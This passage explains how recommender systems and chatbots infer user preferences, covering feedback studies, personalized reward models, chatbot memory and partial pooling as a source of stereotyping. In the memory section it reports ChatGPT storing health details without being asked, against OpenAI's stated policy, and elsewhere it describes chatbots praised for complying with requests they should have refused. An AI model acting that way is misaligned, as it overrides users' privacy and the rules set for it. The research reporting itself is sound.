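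Correcting for reflexive behaviour can introduce a stereotype. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate how a small survey could help by imagining one that finds 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer regrets. They call this a useful rule to apply more broadly. But stocking pantries by that rule would leave too few Doritos for a 50-year-old who enjoys a large bag without regret.

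### Stated and revealed preferences in the news

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the two for 698 users of news recommenders. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. When the researchers shuffled the lists of interests between users, the figure was still 62%, which means that much of the agreement came from categories that many people choose.

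The full lists agreed less. Each user's score was the number of categories that appeared in both their stated interests and their most-read categories, divided by the number that appeared in either. Someone who names politics and sport but mostly reads sport, health and crime would score 1/4, or 0.25. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists. Stated interests therefore contained some information about the individual, but they missed much of what people read.

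Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 social media users in the US aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

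Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Its interviews are more useful for understanding what a reaction means. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post brought many similar ones, although the like was not a request for more.

### Feeds that ask users to reflect

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose using algorithms to help people work out what they would choose after the most careful reflection. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a small system of this kind for the YouTube Shorts video feed. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass can suggest a preference to avoid such clips. It also asks users whether borderline videos fit their stated preferences. It changes the feed by adding or removing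 videos directly, and by searching for and playing suitable videos in a background tab to influence YouTube's recommendations.

In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos of the kind users had asked to see more of made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 20% of the other group's feeds. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw.

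The versions differed in more than the reminders to reflect. Compass also ran its background searches automatically, about 22 times per person compared with 6 in the other group, and only Compass inserted videos directly. The better match may therefore come more from this automatic steering than from reflection. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the groups were small.

### Why stated preferences are also unreliable

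All these comparisons depend on what people say they want, and people may give the answer that makes them look good. In the Facebook audit, users could have hidden a preference for friends of their own race. Agan and colleagues asked 50 of them what the study was about, and none mentioned race. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but users may still have given polite ratings out of habit.

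People may also lack the knowledge to turn a stated value into a choice. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for a fictional user, two wanted it to be educational and trustworthy but did not know which news sources were reliable, so they ended up choosing the kind of attention-grabbing posts that an engagement-based ranking would favour. Another participant said a person might feel liberal on some days and not on others, so even an honest answer can go out of date.

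Stated preferences can favour a person's own group too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see each of about 20 tweets, then simulated a timeline of the ten they wanted most. The new timeline was less partisan and contained less hostility between political groups, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. It contained no less hostility towards the other side.

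## How chatbots learn from a user's reactions

Researchers had to interview news readers to find out what a like or a click meant. Chatbot users can reply to the chatbot, so they often explain their reactions without being asked. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and gets one with a cream sauce. The table lists some possible reactions and the labels that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses for them.

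| Reaction | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I'd like a light pasta dinner" | Rephrasing |
| Complaint | "That's not what I meant" | Make aware without correction |
| Correction | "Use olive oil instead of cream" | Make aware with correction |
| Request for something missing | "How long do I boil it?" | Ask for clarification |
| Thanks | "Great, that's perfect" | Positive feedback |
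| Edit | The user crosses out the cream | None |
| Leaving | The user closes the window | None |

Researchers usually call all of this implicit feedback, although the person who asks for olive oil is stating a preference outright. The labels apply only to messages, not to edits or departures. An edit can be very informative, since crossing out the cream shows exactly what the person would change. But people often edit in another program, so the chatbot has no record of it. Leaving is as ambiguous as a missing click, because the person may have given up or may have started cooking.

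Liu and colleagues labelled conversations automatically by giving GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, the full text of each conversation and some labelled examples. The model chose a label for each user message after the first. They studied two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were testing and comparing chatbots, while WildChat users had free access to OpenAI's models for everyday tasks in exchange for sharing their conversations.

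### How often people react, and to what

Liu and colleagues also labelled 108 conversations by hand and found feedback in 72% of the follow-up messages from LMSYS and 92% of those from WildChat. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

Both figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset in which every conversation contained feedback, and the 34 from WildChat were long, with about six user messages each. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a WildChat average of about 2.5 in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta. They used a larger model, GPT-4o, to sort WildChat messages, and their figures imply that about 45% of follow-ups were reactions to the previous answer. In 36% the user tried again with some feedback, in 7% they repeated the request, and in 2% they expressed satisfaction. The other 55% were new requests,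 including heavily reworded versions of the original one.

Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on, partly because satisfied users leave sooner. After the fifth turn, 83% of the messages in Jin and colleagues' analysis were new attempts with feedback.

Automatic labels are much less reliable than human ones. Two of the researchers agreed well when they labelled the same conversations, but Liu and colleagues' classifier found only 36% of the feedback in them, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Feedback made up about 83% of the follow-ups in that set, so messages picked at random would have contained feedback more often than the ones the classifier flagged.

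Liu and colleagues then checked whether something other than a poor answer could explain the complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. The requests that led to complaints were slightly worse written than average in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. Most people therefore probably complained because the answer did not give them what they wanted.

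Praise was a riskier signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users praising chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. A model that learned to repeat whatever earned praise would also learn to comply with such requests.

### Training on the content of complaints

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to negative feedback. For one training set, they gave it only the original request. For the other, they also gave it the old answer and the user's complaint, so if someone had asked for a chart and then for a y-axis label, the new answer could include the label from the start. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

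GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the test. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. Each cell shows the score without complaints in the training data, then the score with them.

| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
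| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long ones. With complaints, Vicuna's WildBench scores fell below the 26.0 it had before this training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Another possible reason is that some complaints express one person's taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on that complaint teaches the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. This example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend,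 2026), in which a model classified only 48% of real complaints as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question.

### Do automatic judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless argue that feedback is a strong signal and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement it brings. To test this, they planted four kinds of error in 500 good answers, making 2,000 flawed ones. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users deletes every user. They then had a language model try to improve each flawed answer, either with no help or with a simulated user comment explaining how to fix it. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

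| Model and type of problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen and the planted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead.) Even a comment saying only that something was wrong helped a little, raising Gemini's rate on planted errors from 86% to 90%.

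A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the comment. Where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred the corrected answer from Gemini 3 Flash in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the answer that was still wrong. For the weaker Qwen, the figures were 81% and 54%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that a judge tends to miss the same errors that a similar model can't find on its own.

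The evidence from planted errors is strong, because human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic decisions about which errors were gone. Agreement was much lower for real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the judge may have been right in some of the cases where it seemed wrong.

The experiment also tested only revisions, not training. Poor judging can't easily explain the results of Liu and colleagues, because the same GPT-4 judge scored models trained on complaints higher in one benchmark and lower in the other. Both findings could be right, since a complaint helps a model fix the answer it is about, but training on it may not improve answers to other people's questions.

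### Changing the model's weights

A complaint can help in later conversations only if the system stores what it learned. One way to store it is to change the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that all users share. Jin and colleagues do this with Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). First, a language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description of their preferences, called a persona, which might include a preference for answers with statistics.

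One version of RLHI, called user-guided rewrites, starts from messages in which a user tries a request again and adds feedback. The model rewrites its earlier answer to reflect the feedback. Training then treats the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, making the rewrite more likely relative to the original for that request and persona.

The training method, direct preference optimization, uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. An answer's score is

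score = β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy of the starting model)

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the rewrite and halved that of the original. If β is 1, their scores are ln 2 and −ln 2. The difference is 1.39, so the formula gives an 80% chance that the user prefers the rewrite. Training adjusts the weights to raise this percentage.

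Users give no useful feedback after many requests, so Jin and colleagues also developed a version with user-based rewards. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them with the persona as input. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. Both versions train the weights to write for a given persona in general and keep what is particular to the user in the persona itself.

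They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it on the later conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with the one the user had originally received. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new answer when the model was given a persona.

| Training | Better fit to the persona | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites without feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
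| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 52.5% |

The user's feedback added about 8 points to both measures. It added only about one point on AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for answer length) and Arena-Hard, two general benchmarks that aren't based on a particular user. This fits the idea that a model mainly learns about the people who gave the feedback.

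Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality data, including rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. Without this filtering, the overall gain from user-guided rewrites shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about automatic judges, the filter may also have discarded some good corrections.

The o3 results show that the model can follow a persona, but they are weaker evidence that the persona is correct, because the judge worked from a summary of the same history. In a separate test, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time, but they were judging on behalf of the original users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers replaced them with new ones written by Llama. They kept the users' original complaints, so some may not have matched the new answers.

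### Giving the reward model a user

Jin and colleagues used a ready-made reward model and added the persona to its input. A system can also train the reward model itself to predict the choices of different people. If r(A, u) is the score of answer A for user u, the formula becomes

P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, u) − r(B, u)))

Because the formula includes u, the difference in scores can be positive for the 90 people in the earlier example who wanted a brief answer and negative for the 10 who wanted a detailed one. Four methods represent u in different ways.

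P-RLHF (personalised reinforcement learning from human feedback) learns a vector for each user in the training data, much as matrix factorization learns one for Mira from her listening. A new user gets a generic vector. In one variant, each user's vector is a weighted mix of a few shared vectors, so the model represents users by how closely they resemble certain types.

Variational preference learning (VPL) adds an encoder, a network that converts a few of a person's past choices into a vector. The system can therefore adapt to a new user after a few comparisons, without more training. The encoder produces a range of plausible vectors instead of just one, to represent uncertainty about the person.

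Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a transformer on the preferences of many groups, such as survey respondents in different countries. Given several questions and one group's answers, the transformer predicts that group's answer to a new question without storing a vector. It can do the same with one person's answers. If the answers summarise a whole country, everyone from that country gets the same prediction.

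PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization) represents a user with a written summary of their earlier conversations. One language model writes the summary, and a reward model uses it to predict which of two answers the user will choose. The summariser earns a reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns to include the details that help predict choices. The reward model trains at the same time and learns to use the summaries.

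A summary such as "wants sources and dislikes small talk" is more practical than a list of numbers because the user can read and correct it, and a different language model can use it too. But if the summary also includes "is a student", the reward model may predict the user's other preferences from what students usually prefer.

### Written memories that change after a mistake

A chatbot can also keep notes about a person and read them before answering, without changing any weights. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, PAHF. It asks a question when it lacks information, acts, and updates its notes if the user corrects it.

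In their example, a robot has to bring Kate her favourite drink. It has no notes about her, so it asks, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the robot relies on its notes and brings Coke again. Kate says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the robot records the exception. On the third day it brings tea, but she now wants coffee, so it has to revise the note.

To update its notes on a user's preferences, a language model first checks whether the user's comment contains a preference worth keeping, which "Thank you" does not. The model then condenses the preference into a short note and compares it with the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, it merges them into one that replaces the old note. Otherwise it adds the new note.

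Questions and corrections prevent different errors. When the system detects that it lacks information, a well-chosen question with three equally likely answers can cut the chance of error to about a third, and two such questions to about a ninth. But the system won't ask a question if it treats an outdated note as reliable. A correction then limits the errors to one per change of preference, if the user reveals the right choice and the system updates its notes immediately.

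Liang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users with deliberately unusual preferences, so that the agent could not guess them from common sense. After a learning period, the agent had to choose or place household objects without further help. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated the procedure.

| Agent | Success with original preferences | Success after the change |
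|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32% | 45% |
| Questions only | 54% | 36% |
| Corrections only | 68% | 68% |
| Questions and corrections | 71% | 69% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It relied on its old notes, so it rarely asked. Corrections accounted for most of the final success rate, while questions mainly prevented early mistakes.

In this experiment, language models played the users and corrected the agent's mistakes. A real person in Kate's place might drink the Coke without correcting the agent. PAHF leaves its notes unchanged when it gets no feedback, so it would bring her Coke again.

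### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

ChatGPT has kept written memories on a large scale. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people, mostly in Europe and the US, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them.

Only 4% of the entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

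GPT-4o found psychological information in 52% of the entries, including one about a user's fear of failure. About three quarters of these entries recorded desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals. ChatGPT had also stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such sensitive details unless the user asked.

Dash and colleagues found an average word overlap of 84% between a memory and the user's wider history, which included earlier memories. They describe this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users said. Overlap with the message that triggered the memory was only 47%. A memory can repeat a user's words and still be false, and a mistaken memory could make a later copy of itself look well grounded.

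They therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories were rated low only because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others were hasty inferences. For example, when one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

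That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. Like one of Grundy's triggers, the guess assumes that what is usually true of people who make such a request is true of this user. Once ChatGPT has stored the guess as a fact, it can rely on it in later answers even if the user never mentions the band again.

Dash and colleagues propose AttributionShield, a tool that would warn users before they send a revealing message. It predicts the memory ChatGPT might create and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o rated the new wording more private in 94% or 100% of cases, depending on the version of the tool. Two of the researchers judged that 87% or 91% of the rewritten questions still served their purpose.

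The tool protects privacy by giving the chatbot less to learn from, so it also removes details that could have improved later answers. It might not have helped in the Nirvana example, because the user had said nothing personal and ChatGPT inferred a personal detail anyway.

The study covers the saved memories that ChatGPT created one entry at a time. OpenAI has since changed the system, adding a feature called Dreaming in 2025 and introducing a new version in 2026. Gangwar (June 2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the new version could update memories as time passed. It was available first to paying users in the US. According to Thurrott, OpenAI said that saved memories had often become stale or contradictory. Thurrott quoted the example of a user who was both training for a marathon and nursing a sprained ankle. Users can switch back to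 the old system.

The percentages from Dash and colleagues may therefore not apply to the newer system, which is also harder to check. Users can review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says it may be incomplete, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Removing a mistake can also take several steps because, according to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and the same information may remain in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps.

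## Why a profile with little data falls back on group averages

ChatGPT turned a single request for bands like Nirvana into a stored fact about the user. The request was some evidence of that person's taste, but a system also needs a rule for how much one request should count. Partial pooling provides one by giving a person's own record more weight, relative to the group average, as the record grows.

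Suppose a film service predicts how Omar, a new subscriber, will rate action films out of 100. He is a student, and students on the service give action films an average of 70. If Omar rated hundreds of them, his average would be 40, but the service has only the ratings he has given so far. These vary because some action films are much better than others.

### The formula

The calculation needs four numbers:

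- m, the group mean, is 70.
- t, the spread between people, is 10. This is the standard deviation of students' true averages, so about two thirds of students have a true average between 60 and 80.
- s, the noise, is 20. This is the standard deviation of one person's ratings around that person's true average.
- n is the number of action films Omar has rated.

The service could simply use Omar's average so far, which has a mean squared error of s²/n. Or it could ignore his ratings and guess m, which has a mean squared error of t² across all students. If it gives a student's own average a weight of w and the group mean a weight of 1 − w, the mean squared error across students is

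w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

A larger w lets in more of the noise in the ratings, while a smaller one ignores more of the real differences between students. The total is lowest when w × s²/n = (1 − w) × t², which rearranges to

w = n t² / (n t² + s²)

The estimate is then w × (own average) + (1 − w) × m. With no ratings, w is 0 and the estimate is the group mean. In this example s²/t² is 4, so the group mean counts as much as four of Omar's ratings.

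| Ratings | Weight on Omar's own average | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 46 |

These are averages over the ratings Omar might give. If the first film was unusually good and he gave it 60, the estimate would be 68.

### Who gains and who loses

After one rating, a student's own average has a mean squared error of 400. Pooling cuts this to 0.2² × 400 + 0.8² × 100 = 80 on average across the group. But Omar's expected estimate of 64 is 24 points too high, which raises his mean squared error to 16 + 24² = 592.

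| Ratings | Own average only | Pooled, all students | Pooled, Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 592 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 16 | 25 | 20 | 52 |

Omar is an extreme case. If students' true averages follow a normal distribution, only about one student in 740 is as far below the mean as he is. Pooling lowers the expected error of anyone whose true average is within √(2t² + s²/n) of the group mean. That distance is 24.5 points after one rating, which leaves out 1.4% of students, and 15 points after sixteen, which leaves out 13%. More data increases the number of people who would be better off without pooling, although each of them loses less.

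In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They estimated the group mean and the spread from the same 18 records. Most of the early differences turned out to be noise, so each prediction gave the player's own record a weight of only 0.21 and the group mean the rest. Compared with using each player's own record alone, this cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18.

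One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom Efron and Morris had included as a hard case. He began with .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season. Pooling predicted .290, slightly further off than his own early average. Efron and Morris therefore tried limiting how far the group could move any player's estimate. In theory, the version they describe in most detail keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error and lowers the worst possible expected error for one player from 4.6 to 1.5 times the error of using his own record.

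With this cap, the prediction for Clemente was .351, almost exactly right. But the cap worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who began with .178 and then hit .316, from .244 to .218. The cap makes predictions more accurate for people who really are unusual and less accurate for people whose early record is misleading, and 45 at-bats are too few to tell them apart.

A lower total error is also weak evidence that the group is meaningful. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss a version of the baseball problem that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago. Pulling all 19 numbers towards their common average still lowers the expected total error, although cars have nothing to do with batting. The gain is larger when the true values are close together. By the same reasoning, a film service that pooled its subscribers by star sign should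 do better than one that didn't pool at all. To find out whether grouping by star sign or student status is informative, the service would have to compare it with pooling all subscribers together.

### Four ways the guess can go wrong

Starting Omar at 70 is already stereotyping in the broad sense, but it can be a reasonable first guess, and so can the revised estimate of 64 after his first rating. Four faults make a guess like this hard to defend.

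The group mean may be wrong. If students' real average is 60 and the service uses 70, a typical student gets expected estimates of 68, 65 and 62 after one, four and sixteen ratings. The error shifts the estimates for everyone in the group in the same direction. Grundy's original MAN stereotype had this fault on Rich's campus. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which such an error can also spread. One evaluator may have a false belief about a group's average ability, and the next may misjudge how much that belief affected the first one's report. A chatbot risks the same mistake if it treats its own earlier guesses as evidence.

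The system may assume that members of a group vary less than they do. If it has the right mean but sets t to 5 instead of 10, Omar's expected estimate is 55 after sixteen ratings, a value it should have reached after four, and it takes 64 ratings to fall to 46. Halving the assumed spread quadruples the number of ratings a person has to provide. This fault is easy to miss because the predictions are still right on average. It makes predictions for members of a group too similar, which a homogenization test is designed to detect, but correct pooling also makes predictions more alike than people are. After one rating, the correct estimates for students would have a standard deviation of only 4.5, although the standard deviation of their true averages is 10.

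The system may fail to update. If the service calculates a profile at sign-up and leaves w at 0.2, Omar's expected estimate is 64 whether he has given one rating or a thousand. The service is then stereotyping him despite the evidence, even if its original guess was sound.

Finally, the system may use the wrong group. Omar might be a 55-year-old who has gone back to university, and people of his age might give action films an average of 45. Pooling with that group would give an expected estimate of 44 after one rating. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the formula doesn't specify whether to pool Omar with students or with 55-year-olds. According to Onuchic, economic theories of discrimination have the same gap, since they include almost no account of which traits define the groups.

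One bad estimate isn't enough to detect any of these faults, because a service with the right mean, spread and group would also put Omar at about 64 after one rating.

### When the guess decides what a person sees

The example so far assumes that Omar rates films regardless of what the service predicts. But a service often gets no evidence about what it doesn't recommend, as with Mira and the folk song. Suppose the film service recommends action films only to people whose estimate is above 60, and people rate only what it recommends. Omar starts at 70 and dislikes the action films he sees. After about three ratings, his estimate falls below 60 and the service stops recommending them.

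Lena, a retired subscriber, would give action films an average of 90, but the mean for retired people is 50. The service never recommends one to her, so it never gets a rating and its estimate for her stays at 50. Her log also contains no sign of this mistake. If she likes the dramas the service recommends, every recommendation looks like a success.

Only overestimates, therefore, correct themselves. Komiyama and Noda, whose work Onuchic reviews, found the same pattern in a model of hiring and called it perpetual underestimation. Each firm hires whoever looks best on past data. If chance makes a minority group look worse than it is, firms stop hiring from it and so get no new data to correct the impression. In their model, either subsidising exploration or temporarily requiring firms to interview at least one minority finalist reduced the problem and improved overall welfare. The film service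 could similarly recommend an occasional action film to people with low estimates. Two such films would raise Lena's expected estimate to 63. However, Onuchic cites another model in which the interview rule backfires because firms evaluate minority candidates less accurately.

The kind of feedback also affects how long an initial choice lasts. In Onuchic's account, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici imagine an employer choosing between two workers who seem almost equally good. In a job where only successes are visible, such as research, the employer soon turns to the second worker if the first has none. Where only failures are visible, as with airline pilots, the first worker keeps the job until something goes wrong, so the second may never get a chance. Chatbot users complain more often than they praise, so a default style that a user finds merely acceptable could last for the same reason.

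The initial belief doesn't need any basis. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) found that one arbitrary but rewarding encounter can discourage people from trying alternatives that are as good or better. This was enough to produce stereotypes about groups that did not differ.

A false belief about a group can also become true. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) simulated two groups whose members had almost no opinion about latte and didn't associate it with either group. By the end, people in both groups thought of latte as a Group A drink, and Group A members had come to like it while Group B members had come to dislike it. A simulation can show only that this is possible. If it happened on a real service, checking the group means against the data would reveal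 no fault, because the means would be correct.

### A first guess from a language model

A new service has no earlier users from whom to estimate m and t. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) use a language model instead. For a traveller in Switzerland, they ask the model how many francs the person would pay to save an hour, and how much extra the person would pay to take a train rather than a proposed high-speed underground line if time and cost were equal. They convert the answers into starting weights for a choice model that extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The traveller's actual choices then update these weights.

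The test covered 100 people from each of seven sets of survey responses and travel records. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it was given any of that person's choices. The method in the last column used the choices of hundreds of other people in the same dataset.

| Choice | No prior knowledge | Language model, task only | Language model, task and personal details | Other people's choices and personal details |
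|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer, US | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With personal details, the language model improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over the method without prior knowledge. The largest gains are somewhat inflated because that method did worse than chance on the two travel datasets. For the London trips, random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the gain falls from 40 points to 37 when measured against chance.

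Most of the improvement came from knowing about the task rather than the person. Details such as age, gender and income raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. The only statistically significant drop was for credit cards, where age, gender and income were the only details available. The London details included whether people had a driving licence or a free travel pass, and the beer details included how often they bought beer. These facts bear directly on the choice, which probably explains much of the benefit. Except for London trips and beer, the details added less than 2 points to the method based on other people's choices, so they may have contained little useful information for the other five choices.

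Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model's guess. On log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it would take about 6 to 40 people. On accuracy, it would take no more than about six, except for beer, where it would take about 65. On three datasets, one observed choice removed the guess's advantage in accuracy over starting with no knowledge.

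The language model was much worse at judging how much people vary. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each of its answers about the Swiss travellers. They had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from people's choices as fast as it did with a fixed spread the researchers had chosen. In the partial pooling formula, making t 16 times too small means a person needs 256 times as many observations to get the same weight. Asking the model eight times and using the differences between its answers didn't help, because the answers varied far less than the travellers did. The final method therefore takes only the mean from the language model.

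### Asking a few questions first

A system can also ask new users about their preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPE, a method that learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It asks a new user about the preference that should reveal most about the rest, updates its predictions and chooses the next question. After five questions it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a language model uses that profile to write the answer.

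In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both whether they want a conversational tone. The first user strongly does, so the next question is about humour, while the second strongly does not, so the next question is about formal definitions. CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning on a single score at the end of each conversation asks both users the same five questions and finds one preference for the first user and none for the second.

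The scores below run from 0 (an answer written with no knowledge of the user's preferences) to 100 (an answer written with full knowledge of them).

| Type of problem | Average preferences, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
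| Mean | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

Giving everyone the average preferences, without asking anything, is a harder baseline for CAPE to beat than reinforcement learning. This baseline, shown in the first column, beat reinforcement learning on three of the four types of problem. With its five questions, CAPE scored about 5 points higher than the baseline. CAPE's large lead over reinforcement learning doesn't come from a bigger model, since CAPE has about 12,000 parameters and the language model has 8 billion.

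Language models played the users and judged the answers. Real people give inconsistent answers and change their minds, but Bose and colleagues deliberately kept the simulated users' behaviour simple. They also removed preferences that fewer than three users had, so the test doesn't show how CAPE treats people with the rarest preferences.

CAPE reduces the need for group averages but still relies on what is typical. When a user rejects a conversational tone, it predicts that they want formality, because most people who give that answer do. Someone who wants plain, brief answers with no chat and no formal definitions would have to correct that prediction. Bose and colleagues warn that the correlations CAPE learns could also carry social biases. They recommend telling users when an answer relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct those inferences.

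### Is it fair to use the group at all?

Economists use the partial pooling formula to model discrimination. In 1972, Edmund Phelps applied it to an employer who sees a job applicant's test score and group but not the applicant's true skill. The employer's best estimate of skill is a weighted average of the score and the group mean. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines statistical discrimination, which requires no hostility towards the group, as using observable characteristics, such as race or gender, as a proxy for relevant ones that the decision-maker can't observe.

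The person judged may still object. Suppose Omar and another subscriber have each given the same four action films an average rating of 40. The other subscriber belongs to a group with a mean of 50, so the service estimates 45 for that person and 55 for Omar. The two behaved identically, so the estimates differ only because of their groups. Onuchic calls this discrimination at the individual level. If the numbers were test scores, the two would get different wages. As in Beeghly's example of the woman presumed to be empathetic, the person can object even if the generalisation is true.

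If the group means are correct, each group's average estimate equals its true average, so no group gets less than it should overall. For this reason, the economists Aigner and Cain denied in 1977 that Phelps's model described economic discrimination. But Omar's complaint is about his own estimate, which can still be wrong when his group's average is right.

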